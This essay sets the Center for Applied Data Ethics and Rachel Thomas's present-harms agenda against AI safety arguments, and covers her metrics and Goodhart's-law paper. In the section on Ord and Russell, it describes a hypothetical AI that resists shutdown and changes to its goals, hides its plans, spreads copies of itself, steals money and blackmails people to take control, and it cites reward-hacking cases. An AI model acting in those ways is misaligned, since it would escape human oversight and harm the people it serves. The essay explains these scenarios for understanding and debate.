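# The Center for Applied Data Ethics and the divide between AI ethics and AI safety

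## The center and the two research communities, 2019 to 2021

The Center for Applied Data Ethics (CADE) opened at the University of San Francisco in August 2019. Its founding director, Rachel Thomas, is a mathematician and data scientist who co-founded fast.ai, best known for its free online course in deep learning. The center ran courses, seminars and fellowships on present-day harms, meaning those that deployed data and AI systems are already causing to identifiable people. Such systems include a facial recognition product that fails more often on Black women and a hospital algorithm that recommends extra care for fairly healthy white patients ahead of sicker Black ones.

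This work belongs to AI ethics, the research community concerned mainly with fairness, accountability and rights in AI systems already in use. Another community, AI safety, is concerned mainly with keeping increasingly capable AI systems under control and avoiding catastrophe. Around 2019, its members worried most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which did not yet exist. An AGI would be able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. AI safety researchers feared that losing control of such a system would create an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

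People in both communities want AI to turn out well for society, and outsiders often assume the two names mean the same thing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson did so until 2022, when he went to work on safety at OpenAI and learned that the two groups "despise each other". In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the mathematician Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, called the quip overly pointed but truer than one might wish.

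### Two communities and their labels

AI safety grew up around a few institutions. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. It later turned to studying the dangers of such a system, and in 2012 became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes how a machine far more capable than people might destroy them in pursuit of its goals. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) credits the book and the simultaneous boom in deep learning with drawing researchers and money into the field.

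The technical agenda came soon after. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, date it to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned the philosophical worry into five engineering problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way that defeats the designer's purpose.

The field of AI safety was still small when CADE opened. As late as 2021 it had no conference of its own, according to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), and its members met at workshops within the big machine learning conferences. Philanthropies devoted to long-term existential risk took an interest in the field, as did leaders of the AI industry. Many researchers had a background in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources,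 or in its offshoot longtermism, which puts great moral weight on future generations. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, which found that the community had close-knit networks and a shared jargon, and relied heavily on trust and reputation.

Roytburg and Miller trace AI ethics to different origins, in critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. In their account, when a system does damage, a safety researcher tends to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher tends to look at the institutions and history behind the system and ask whose interests the objective represented. By 2020 AI ethics had a conference, on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (FAccT), and research centers such as the AI Now Institute at New York University. The funding of AI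 ethics as a whole is harder to establish than that of AI safety, though CADE's funding is well documented.

At the time, people often called the concerns of AI ethics "near-term" and those of AI safety "long-term". *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* describes near-term issues as fairly well understood, with concrete examples and a connection to recent progress in machine learning, and long-term issues as those that might arise far in the future from much more advanced systems. These names matched the forecasts of the day. Häggström recalls that in 2020 and even 2021, people estimated that it would take decades for AI to become powerful enough to decide humanity's future. The most ambitious estimate, by Ajeya Cotra, had a median of about thirty years. Forecasting was also common in safety research itself, as *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) observed, and it kept attention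 on distant dates.

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" never divided the subject matter cleanly. The 2020 definition put long-run effects on race relations and power dynamics under "long-term", although both were common topics in AI ethics. Prunkl (2020) argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the two terms captured researchers' real differences poorly. By 2024 many forecasts had shortened to less than ten years, and Häggström proposed dropping "long-term" for an event that leading experts thought possible within the decade.

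### The center's money, program and people

Thomas (2019) announced the center on August 5 in *USF Launches New Center of Applied Data Ethics*. A week later, the University of San Francisco (2019) reported that Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the craigslist founder's charity, had given $750,000 for the first year. The charity added $500,000 in July 2020 (University of San Francisco, *Craig Newmark Philanthropies Renews Support for Center for Applied Data Ethics*, 2020), bringing the total to $1.25 million over two years. The charity's list of causes included trustworthy journalism, voter protection, gender diversity in technology, and veterans and military families, but not existential risk.

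The center was part of the university's Data Institute, which had already taught evening and weekend courses to more than 900 people from local technology companies, so Thomas had an audience of working practitioners from the start. The five problems she listed as most alarming were unjust bias, surveillance, disinformation, predictive policing without oversight, and technology companies' lack of accountability. She declined to write another set of AI ethics principles because many already existed. The university required every student in its data science master's program to take a data ethics course.

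*Concerned about the impacts of data misuse?* (Thomas, 2019) describes three public seminars from the center's first autumn. Deborah Raji, then a research fellow at the Partnership on AI, opened the series on August 19 by telling the audience that "there are currently real people being affected". Her example was Gender Shades, an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of commercial systems that classify faces by gender. Lawsuits, local bans and federal bills had already cited the audit, and Raji asked how researchers can design audits that lead companies to change their behavior. Ali Alkhatib, who trained in computer science and anthropology, argued that engineers who are serious about justice have to understand the history and culture around a technology. Brian Brackeen, who had founded a company selling facial recognition and had publicly refused to sell it to the police, spoke about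 racial bias in the technology.

A workshop on technology policy followed on November 16 and 17. Technology workers, activists, nonprofit staff and local government employees discussed disinformation, criminal justice, surveillance and mass atrocity. Drawing on the workshop, Thomas advised governments on the center's blog to listen to local communities, beware of nondisclosure agreements that obscure public business, remember that security and safety are different, and not let vendors make policy decisions as if they were design decisions.

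The center opened its fellowships to any discipline but preferred work with a direct practical effect. *Introducing the first cohort of USF CADE Data Ethics Research Fellows* (Thomas, 2020) presented Alkhatib and two other full-time fellows. Razvan Amironesei, a political philosopher, was tracing the history of datasets with researchers at Google to show how bias enters them. Nana Young, a bioethicist, had worked on health disparities in poorer countries. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led the consulting firm Accenture's work on responsible AI, held a separate fellowship in ethical entrepreneurship. When Google dismissed Gebru in late 2020, Alkhatib and Thomas wrote about it, and Thomas (2020) collected their articles with one by Chowdhury on the risks of AI in government work.

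Thomas was still posting on the center's blog in the winter of 2020 to 2021. The date she stopped directing the center is uncertain. An undated page of the USF Center for Applied Data Ethics lists Alkhatib as director and Thomas among past affiliates. *Ali Alkhatib*, a profile in the magazine Offscreen, gives his title as interim director. Thomas later became a professor of practice at Queensland University of Technology in Brisbane and is now, according to her biography, *About*, a master's student in microbiology and immunology.

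The university added AI to the center's name in 2023, according to the USF Center for AI & Data Ethics' *Who We Are*. Robert Clements, a statistician who came from the health-care industry, now directs the center, which lists bias, privacy, explainable AI and regulation among its research areas. The center's *Research, Projects & Publications* includes a student project to build software that helped the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California review police body-camera footage for a class action over racial profiling.

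### The Applied Data Ethics course

The fullest evidence of the center's priorities is a course Thomas taught on six Monday evenings between January and March 2020 and put online in August. Thomas (2020), in *Applied Data Ethics, a new free course*, said she had chosen topics that were "urgent and practical, causing real harm right now". The *Syllabus* has six lessons and 27 required items.

The first lesson covered disinformation, with journalism on coronavirus rumors and Rachelle Hampton's account of the Black feminists who saw the alt-right threat coming. The second, on bias and fairness, was the most technical. Students watched Arvind Narayanan's lecture on 21 definitions of fairness and read *Datasheets for Datasets*, in which Gebru and colleagues proposed standard documentation for training data. Thomas left philosophy until the third lesson because she wanted students to see concrete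 cases before any theory. Even then, the readings leaned toward practice: a toolkit for engineers by the philosopher Shannon Vallor, Langdon Winner's essay on whether artifacts have politics, and Ian Bogost's "Enough With the Trolley Problem".

The fourth lesson covers privacy and surveillance. Its required reading includes a *New York Times* investigation of location tracking by phone apps and Alvaro Bedoya's argument for treating privacy as a civil right. In the fifth, Thomas asked what produces scandals, rather than examining them one by one, and pointed to venture capitalists' desire for rapid growth, the design of the platforms and an excessive reliance on metrics. The reading list includes her own essay on metrics, whose subject is close to what safety researchers call reward hacking. The last lesson is about algorithmic colonialism, in which companies from one country deploy technology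 across many others and extract data and profit while knowing little about those places. Its central text is Abeba Birhane's paper on Africa.

No lesson deals with AGI, human extinction or the control of highly capable systems. The readings are mostly by fairness researchers, sociologists, journalists, and philosophers of technology. This selection is good evidence of what Thomas thought working professionals most needed to learn in six evenings, but weak evidence of her view of longer-term concerns, because a teacher can leave out a concern without thinking it mistaken. She wrote that the class was not exhaustive, that the reading list had been very hard to cut down, and that more than 250 other technology ethics syllabi varied enormously in what they covered.

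CADE's funder, speakers, fellows and readings placed it firmly within AI ethics. The center's announcements, seminar listings and staff pages list no AI safety organization as a partner, speaker, host or funder, though they would not record informal contact. The closest link is an optional reading in the final lesson, a paper on the limits of ethical principles and the tensions between them. Its lead author, Jess Whittlestone, later co-wrote the history of AI existential safety with Burden and Clarke, but the paper itself is not about extinction.

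### How separate the communities are

Roytburg and Miller tried to use publications to measure how far apart the two fields are, which one center's guest list cannot show. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve machine learning, language processing and specialist conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model discard false matches. This left 6,442 papers. About 45 percent matched only safety terms, 46 percent only ethics terms, and 9.5 percent both. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set.

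Roytburg and Miller's main finding is that 83.1 percent of collaborations stay within one field. This is partly a result of their method. They labeled each author by the keywords in the author's own papers, and co-authors share the keywords of their joint papers, so they tend to receive the same label whatever their wider interests. In addition, 51 percent of the authors on the map had matched terms from both fields, which is hard to reconcile with two completely separate groups.

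The other measurements point to a real but moderate gap. Chains of at most five co-authorships connect 16.9 percent of safety-ethics pairs of authors, against 21.5 percent when the labels are shuffled at random. Roytburg and Miller also stress the dependence on a few go-betweens, since the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the fields. With shuffled labels the figure is still 52.9 percent, so most of this dependence comes from a few prolific people connecting the whole network rather than from the split between ethics and safety.

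The data also omit journals, preprints, company reports and everything before 2020, and co-authorship cannot show who reads whose work. CADE would barely appear on a co-authorship map, because so much of its output was seminars, essays and teaching.

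## Rachel Thomas's case for putting present harms first

Thomas made her case mostly in blog posts and talks, starting two years before the center opened. In *Thoughts on OpenAI, reinforcement learning, and killer robots*, Thomas (2017) explained how fast.ai differed from OpenAI, which she was often asked about. Both were nonprofits at the time and valued openness. But OpenAI, which by her account had $1 billion from Elon Musk, employed an elite research team to work toward AGI, while fast.ai taught people from many backgrounds to use existing methods. Some of its students were trying to stop illegal deforestation, and others were helping farmers in India prove how much land they owned so they could get crop insurance.

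Thomas called AGI "a very long-term goal" and found it hard to empathize with Musk's fear of killer robots. She mainly questioned whether it made sense to spend $1 billion on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which sequences of actions work, without similar investments in addressing mass unemployment, wealth inequality and the racial and gender biases that algorithms were absorbing. She also wanted more effort to get the technology to people working in medicine and agriculture.

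Thomas's argument assumes that superintelligent machines are distant, though not that they are impossible or harmless. She offered little support for that assumption beyond the state of the research, which she described as teaching computers to beat Atari games. The assumption was common, and three years later many forecasters still expected a wait of decades. Her argument also assumes that the two kinds of spending compete, but a donor who stops funding work on AGI will not necessarily fund work on inequality instead.

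In January 2019 Thomas listed five things that scared her about AI: systems with no way to correct mistakes, the ease of dodging responsibility, bias, the pursuit of metrics above all else, and big technology companies' lack of accountability. She introduced the list by agreeing with Jeff Dean, then head of AI at Google, and Andrew Ng, the founder of Coursera, that warnings about sentient robots were overblown and that other harms got too little attention. Most safety researchers worry about capable machines with the wrong goals, sentient or not, so dismissing sentient robots does not answer their concern. Thomas also gave a long-term reason for urgency, which was that the biases companies were building into products might affect people for ages and become much harder to undo.

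These two posts appear to contain Thomas's most direct remarks on the subject. No other title in her *Archive*, which runs from 2015 to 2026, mentions superintelligence or killer robots. In *A Decade of Writing Stuff That People, To My Surprise, Actually Read*, Thomas (2025) looked back at the 2019 list and said she "was (and still am) alarmed" about the harm AI was already doing in health care, employment and policing.

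### Bias and surveillance

Thomas's main example of bias was Gender Shades, the audit that Raji had discussed at the center's first seminar. The auditors measured the accuracy of commercial systems separately for darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women and men. IBM's system was 99.7 percent accurate on light-skinned men and about 65 percent accurate on dark-skinned women, so its error rate for the women was more than 100 times as high.

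The developers had not trained or tested their products on enough darker faces. Some people argued that darker skin is simply harder for computers to recognize, but Thomas (2020) pointed out in *Data Ethics*, a textbook chapter she co-wrote, that within a year of the bad publicity the companies had made their systems nearly as accurate on darker skin as on lighter.

In *The real risk of AI is how it concentrates power*, the edited text of a talk from late 2021, Thomas (2023) argued that equal accuracy across groups does not justify using a system. Her example was police use of facial recognition to identify Black people protesting against police racism. If the system makes a mistake, the police may arrest the wrong person. If it works, they can identify people for taking part in a protest, which she considered a threat to civil rights. Better accuracy on darker skin reduces mistaken arrests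 but makes it easier to identify protesters.

In *8 Things You Need to Know about Surveillance*, Thomas (2019) described one such case. In 2015 the Baltimore police used facial recognition on people protesting the death in custody of Freddie Gray, a young Black man, and arrested protesters with outstanding warrants. Thomas feared that surveillance would also deter people from protesting at all. During the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, people waited in long lines for paper subway tickets because they worried that the authorities could track their usual smart cards. The lines are good evidence that people feared tracking, but they don't show whether anyone stayed home, which Thomas left as a question.

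Some companies later restricted who could use their products. In June 2020 Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its Rekognition system, and Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments. Import AI (2020), a newsletter on AI research, listed both announcements alongside Gender Shades.

Thomas was also concerned about errors in surveillance data. A California police database of suspected gang members included 42 babies, 28 of whom were recorded as having admitted to being members, and it had no process for correcting an entry. People also cannot protect themselves by opting out, since someone who refuses to buy a video doorbell still appears in the neighbors' footage. Thomas therefore compared privacy to clean air, which consumers cannot secure individually.

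*AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (Thomas and Bartolo, 2022) extended the comparison to algorithmic harm in general. A single release of waste from a refinery may do little damage while years of releases do a great deal, and laws built around individual rights handle such cases poorly. The paper's opening example was ID.me, a service that verified the identity of people claiming US unemployment benefits. It failed to recognize Bill Baine's face, and he went without benefits for months. The number of people receiving benefits fell by 40 percent in the three weeks after the service began. Thomas and Bartolo acknowledged that some of the missing claimants were presumably fraudsters and that it was unclear how many were in real need.

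### Disinformation and the evidence on YouTube

The weakest evidence in Thomas's case concerns YouTube. In January 2019 she wrote that the site was "helping to radicalize people into white supremacy", and the 2020 textbook chapter explains how she thought this happened. YouTube recommended the videos that would keep people watching longest. Controversial videos hold attention, so the system began to recommend more conspiracy videos. People who like conspiracy theories also watch a lot of online video, so they spent more time on YouTube, which led the system to recommend even more of these videos. Other viewers then developed extreme views and added to the demand.

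This account is right only if the system promotes extreme videos beyond what viewers would have chosen anyway and watching them changes what people believe. Thomas relied on reporting in the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* and on Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer who tracked which videos the site recommended. Records of recommendations are evidence of what the system promotes, but not of whether the videos change beliefs.

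Later studies disagree even about what YouTube's recommendation system promotes. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) found that viewers could reach extremist videos by following recommendations, and van der Breggen and colleagues (2025) reported that the algorithm favors divisive and controversial material. But Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) and Yu and colleagues (2024) concluded that recommendations tend to moderate what people watch, and that people's own preferences explain most of the differences in partisan viewing.

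Figeac and colleagues noticed that most of this research followed users with established viewing histories, which makes it hard to see what YouTube promotes before it has data on a viewer. They ran automated browsers with no history on the French national news section from January 17 to April 10, 2022, the last months before the first round of the presidential election. Each browser opened a random video from the section, played it for about five minutes and then let autoplay choose the next four. More than 12,000 sessions produced 1.31 million recommendations. The researchers found that, among political content, far-left and far-right figures were disproportionately visible from the start and remained so in each session's later recommendations. This supports part of Thomas's account, at least for one section of the site in one country during a campaign. The audit could not test whether recommendations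 change viewers' beliefs, because it used automated browsers instead of people.

Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, did measure attitudes. They surveyed 1,100 US adults in August 2021 and again a year later, asking how far they would support illegal or violent action on issues such as abortion and immigration, and collected their YouTube histories for the months between. They then compared 52 people whose support had risen sharply with 286 whose attitudes had stayed about the same. The videos the first group watched contained language with 13 percent more grievance and 6.8 percent more anger than those the second group watched.

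The finding could reflect radicalization or angry people seeking out angry videos, and the comparison does not separate what YouTube recommended from what people looked for. In the group that became more extreme, exposure to anger and grievance fell over the year, which does not fit well with the idea of a "rabbit hole" that draws viewers steadily deeper. Chandio and Nithyanand also found that channels' output influenced viewing more than viewing influenced their output, which suggests that creators deserve as much attention as the recommendation system.

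So the evidence for a strong, general radicalizing effect is thin. Thomas may still have been right about 2018, since both 2026 papers use data from 2021 and 2022 and YouTube may have changed its system in between. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) still teaches the claim, stating that researchers have shown recommendation algorithms pull people into far-right extremism.

If the effect is small, Thomas's case loses its most dramatic example of harm from optimizing a metric, and her 2019 statements look overconfident. She had blamed YouTube's recommendations for contributing to authoritarian government, white supremacist movements and inaction on climate change. Records of what the site recommended are weak evidence for such large claims. A small average effect could still matter on a site where people watched a billion hours a day, but it would need to be measured.

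Other examples do not depend on anyone changing their beliefs. The 2020 chapter also describes a *New York Times* investigation in which researchers found that YouTube recommended innocent home videos of children to people who had watched other videos of partly clothed children. A ten-year-old's swimming pool video reached 400,000 views this way. In the 2021 talk, Thomas described how people had warned Facebook executives since 2013 that users in Myanmar were inciting violence against an ethnic minority, yet at the start of 2015 the company had only two contractors who spoke Burmese. In 2018 the United Nations found that Facebook had played a "determining role" in the genocide there.

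By 2022 Thomas was more cautious about causal claims. Thomas and Bartolo wrote that platforms had played a significant role in elections from the Philippines to Brazil, but that it was difficult, and perhaps not useful, to say exactly how large that role was. That position is easier to defend than the claim about YouTube, but it makes disinformation harder to rank against other dangers, which weakens an argument about what should come first.

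### How automation concentrates power

In her 2021 talk, Thomas mainly argued that machine learning often concentrates power, meaning that it shifts control over decisions and resources to those who own or deploy the systems. She based this argument on several features of automated decisions. Her main examples were two welfare programs, and she did not mention YouTube.

She started with recourse, a working way for people to get automated decisions about them changed. Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy, needed an aide to help her get out of bed and to get her breakfast. When the state introduced software to decide how much home care people received, she lost 20 hours of help a week. Officials told her only that the algorithm had determined the cut. A long court case revealed that a coding error had reduced care for people with cerebral palsy.

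An explanation alone would not have restored Dobbs's care. The people affected had seen the mistake right away but could not get anyone to act on it. Thomas found the same pattern in a Human Rights Watch report on Europe. In France, an algorithm for food benefits made errors in at least 60,000 cases. One woman's case manager agreed that she deserved her benefits but had no power to reinstate them. Thomas suggested two reasons such systems lack a way to catch mistakes. Agencies often automate to save money, and error checking adds expense. Some people also believe that computers do not make mistakes.

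Automation also lets an organization apply a faulty rule to far more people at little expense. In Australia's Robodebt program, the government used an automated system to tell welfare recipients that it had overpaid them and they owed it money. These claims were often false, but contesting them took documents that most people did not have. According to Thomas, the program created unlawful debts for hundreds of thousands of people and drove some of them to suicide. The older, more manual process had issued 20,000 debts a year, and the automated one issued 20,000 a week. Even if the automated process had been no less accurate, it would have produced about 50 times as many false debts.

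Thomas often heard the objection that human officials are biased and make mistakes too. She agreed, but replied that a machine repeats the same mistake everywhere. She cited an example from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, in which a college student with bipolar disorder wanted a summer job bagging groceries. Every store he applied to used the same psychometric test and rejected him. If managers had made the decisions, some might have been prejudiced, but he could have kept applying until he found one who was not.

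When harm comes to light, automation gives people more ways to avoid responsibility. The creator of the software that cut Dobbs's care was earning royalties from it, but he told a journalist that his company had no duty to explain its decisions. He blamed policymakers for the errors. The policymakers could blame the people who had installed the software, and everyone could blame the software. Thomas credited the researcher danah boyd with observing that algorithms extend bureaucracy, which has long let officials shift blame to others.

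The final step is the feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data it learns from next. If software sends more police to a neighborhood, the police make more arrests there, and those arrests become a reason to send even more police. A model can exaggerate a bias even without a feedback loop. The 2020 chapter by Thomas and her co-author cites a program that predicts people's occupations from their biographies. Women were 14.6 percent of the surgeons in its training data, but only 11.6 percent of the surgeons it identified correctly.

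Thomas concluded that people should ask how a system shifts power, a question she took from the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri, because asking whether it is fair is not enough. She wanted timely appeals that could change a decision, systems designed from the start to let people dispute their results, and a say for the people most affected. These remedies fit her cases well. For example, an official with the authority to correct Dobbs's assessment could have spared Dobbs the court case.

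In Thomas's account, neither welfare case involved especially intelligent software. She had written in January 2019 that the same dynamics apply to simple and complex algorithms. This strengthens her argument, because it means serious harm can happen without AGI. But cases involving such software are little help in predicting what much more capable systems would do.

The talk does not discuss extinction. The contrast with other dangers comes from the words "the real risk" in the title of the version Thomas posted on May 16, 2023, when new chatbots had set off a wide debate about AI. In July the fast.ai site republished the same text without that contrast, as *AI and Power* (Thomas, 2023). The date of the stronger title is uncertain because Thomas has renamed old posts before. For example, her 2019 post on surveillance also appears on her own site, under its original date, as *How IBM Helped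 the Nazis and What That Teaches Us About Surveillance* (Thomas, 2019). The words "the real risk" suggest that she ranked concentrated power above other AI risks, but the text gives no argument against taking extinction seriously.

### Thomas's return to AI

Thomas left the field for her microbiology degree in 2023, burned out from pushing back against companies with far more money and reach. On August 18, 2026, she announced in *My friends all hate AI; I just joined an AI startup* (Thomas, 2026) that she had joined Answer.AI, which grew out of fast.ai, to work on AI in education. She wrote that her friends' objections were largely right, as people were handing their thinking over to AI and machine-written text was swamping the internet, schools and open-source software projects. But she called AI "a genuinely useful technology" beneath the hype, and said that the largest companies' vision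 of it was not the only possible one. Answer.AI's main tool lets users edit the AI's responses and decide for themselves what to do next.

By 2026, her worry about power had grown. When she and Jeremy Howard founded fast.ai in 2016, a small and homogeneous elite controlled AI development, and they hoped to counter this by bringing in people with unlikely backgrounds. Ten years later, she wrote, the handful of billionaires running the top AI labs held more power than ever. She also wrote more about the people who build the technology, whereas her 2021 talk had dealt mainly with the power of agencies and companies that used automated systems on people who could not fight back.

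Thomas also complained that organizations still often treated AI ethics as a marketing exercise, or that it dwelt on "theoretical questions over actual human suffering". She did not say which questions she meant.

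## The case for longer-term risk, and the mechanism both sides describe

Two books published in the center's first year made the case for worrying about AI systems that did not yet exist. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's leading textbook, wrote *Human Compatible*. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote *The Precipice*. Both arguments begin with a machine that follows its designers' instructions.

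### From a stated objective to a permanent loss

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, argued that AI researchers had defined success wrongly. They call a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions achieve its objectives. But machines have no objectives of their own, so they optimize whatever objectives people give them. If people give the wrong objective to a machine more intelligent than they are, Russell wrote, "it will achieve the objective, and we lose". The mathematician Norbert Wiener saw this danger in 1960, after a checkers program learned to play far better than the man who wrote it.

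In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) explained why it is so hard to give an AI system the right objective. In reinforcement learning, designers can write the reward function, which sets the outcomes that earn reward, or have the system infer it by watching people, as when a drone learns to avoid obstacles from an expert pilot. But human values are too complex to write down, and nobody can yet infer them fully from behavior. People also disagree with each other and change their minds. Any attempt in the near future to give a system human values would therefore produce "only a flawed copy" of them. The stated objective is a proxy metric, a measurable substitute for something important that no one can measure directly.

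A flawed copy of human values does little damage in a weak system, but a more capable system can change the world more, so the results end up further from what people wanted. Ord considered this close to a best case, since some developers would be trying to win wars or maximize profits rather than serve human values.

Ord expected a sufficiently intelligent system to prevent people from switching it off if it was going wrong. It would do this even without feeling fear, because a system whose only goal is to maximize reward earns less once it is off. For the same reason, it would resist changes to its reward function, acquire money and computing power, and hide its plans until people could no longer stop it. This idea is known as instrumental convergence. As Häggström explains it, almost any final goal gives an intelligent system the same intermediate goals.

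Ord also sketched how a system without a robot body might take control. It could hide copies of itself on insecure computers, take over millions more, steal money through them, and pay or blackmail people to act for it. Criminals have already done all of these things. He admitted that the last step, from the power of a criminal network to control of the world, was more speculative.

Humanity might survive such a takeover and still permanently lose control of its future, which is why Ord counted it as an existential catastrophe. People usually make a technology safer by learning from accidents, but they could not learn from this one, so they would have to prepare beforehand. Breakthroughs can arrive with little warning. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of atomic power "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech the next day and conceived the nuclear chain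 reaction.

In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an excerpt from the book in *Nautilus*, Ord granted that the case was "clearly speculative" but argued that a speculative case for a large risk can still matter more than a solid case for a tiny one, such as an asteroid strike. In a 2016 survey of leading AI researchers, half put the chance that AGI's long-term impact would be "extremely bad" at 5 percent or more. Concern was therefore common among experts, but their guesses about a technology nobody had built are weak evidence of its danger. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the argument into six premises, gave each a rough probability and put the risk at about 5 percent by 2070. A year later he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent, which shows how loosely the evidence constrains such numbers.

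Ord added that "very few people" were working on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. The field still had no conference of its own, which fits his claim. An additional researcher can often achieve more on a neglected problem than on a crowded one, so his claim gives a reason for some spending on alignment, even to someone who thinks present-day harms matter more. Ord also took those harms seriously, writing that discrimination, mass unemployment and oppressive surveillance could each be the subject of a book.

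### What critics dispute

Some critics doubt that current methods produce intelligence. Konstantine Arkoudas listed many reasoning mistakes by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Häggström replied that people make such mistakes too. He also argued that machines could surpass people, since evolution found human intelligence through a crude search that is unlikely to have reached the maximum. Other critics, including Thomas, thought AGI was too remote to be a priority. Russell compared AI researchers who deny that they will succeed to a bus driver who drives toward a cliff and assures the passengers that the bus will run out of gas first.

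Skeptics also joke that the scenario requires a machine smart enough to take over the world but too stupid to notice that nobody wants this. Ord answered that the machine would notice, which is why it would hide its plans. Researchers don't know how to build a system that corrects its own goals when it finds they conflict with people's. Müller and Cannon similarly argued in 2021 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could work out that killing people to make more paperclips is wrong. Häggström thinks this confuses facts with values, since a machine can know what people consider wrong without caring about it.

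These replies make a persuasive case that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. But the prediction that a system will resist correction also assumes that it will pursue a fixed goal single-mindedly. Russell himself proposed dropping that assumption by building machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore ask permission, accept correction and let people switch them off. If engineers can build such machines, resistance comes from one way of designing AI rather than from intelligence itself. No system in 2020 was capable enough to test the prediction.

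### Goodhart's law and the metrics paper

Thomas reached the first steps of the argument by a different route. In *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, Thomas (2019) wrote that most AI works by optimizing metrics and warned that doing so unthinkingly can cause grave harm. She and David Uminsky, a colleague at the University of San Francisco, expanded the post into a paper while the center was running. They released a preprint in February 2020, and the journal Patterns published it in 2022.

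*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) builds on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the early 1970s, central banks looked for monetary figures that had a stable relationship to inflation and tried to control inflation by targeting them. The relationship usually broke down. The economist Charles Goodhart concluded in 1975 that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019).

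Training an AI model applies this kind of pressure. A neural network has adjustable numbers called parameters. A cost function scores how badly the network performs, and training searches for parameters that make that score low. The measure is therefore the target by definition, and Thomas and Uminsky concluded that AI increases whatever risks come with optimizing metrics.

Their paper summarizes a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who distinguished four ways in which a proxy can fail:

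- **Regressional:** The proxy matches the goal only loosely, so choosing the highest scores also selects for irrelevant things. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone.
- **Extremal:** The proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes. For example, some of the tallest people alive have medical conditions that make running difficult.
- **Causal:** Raising the proxy does not raise the goal, because something else was causing both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of informative answers, which may be both longer and better. A system that learns to write longer answers will not necessarily write better ones.
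- **Adversarial:** Someone games the proxy on purpose. When US officials began to judge teachers mainly by test scores, teachers and principals in several states altered their students' scores.

A proxy can work well at first and then fail. Suppose a video site wants satisfied viewers but measures only minutes watched. It has tutorials, which people watch for 10 minutes and rate 6 out of 10, and documentaries, which they watch for 30 minutes and rate 8. When the recommender switches from an even mix to documentaries alone, average watch time and average rating both rise. Then someone uploads a series full of cliffhangers. People watch it for an hour, regret it, and rate it 3.

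| What the site recommends | Average minutes watched | Average satisfaction (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Half tutorials, half documentaries | 20 | 7 |
| Documentaries only | 30 | 8 |
| Cliffhanger series only | 60 | 3 |

The recommender's metrics improve steadily, but viewers end up much less satisfied than they were at the start. This is an extremal failure, and also an adversarial one if the uploader designed the series to win recommendations.

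Optimizing a proxy is not always harmful. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguished a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They proved that the result depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is extreme. Harm is more likely when the measure greatly overrates a few options, as it does the cliffhanger series. The tendency Thomas and Uminsky identified is therefore real, but its strength depends on the measure.

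### What the paper took from AI safety

Thomas and Uminsky drew on safety research. Besides Manheim and Garrabrant, they cited Victoria Krakovna's list of dozens of reward hacking cases. In one, a program modeled on the Go champion AlphaGo learned to pass forever when the rules allowed it. They also discussed Jessica Taylor's quantilizers, which choose at random from the better-scoring actions in a set of ordinary ones instead of always taking the top-scoring action.

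Suppose cliffhanger series make up 1 percent of the invented site's ordinary recommendations and documentaries about half. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10 percent by watch time would choose a cliffhanger series one time in ten and a documentary nine times in ten. Average satisfaction would be 7.5 instead of 3, and average watch time would be 33 minutes instead of 60. Thomas and Uminsky noted that the method sacrifices some performance and needs a safe set of actions to start from. If cliffhanger series already made up 10 percent of recommendations, the quantilizer would choose only cliffhanger series.

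The paper also distinguishes its subject from reward hacking, a term that usually refers to the behavior of the algorithm itself. Thomas and Uminsky were mainly interested in systems that mix human and algorithmic behavior, and some of their cases involve no AI. When England set targets for emergency room waiting times, some hospitals canceled operations to free up staff, kept patients waiting in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. Official figures showed 90 percent of patients seen within four hours, but only 69 percent of patients surveyed said they had been.

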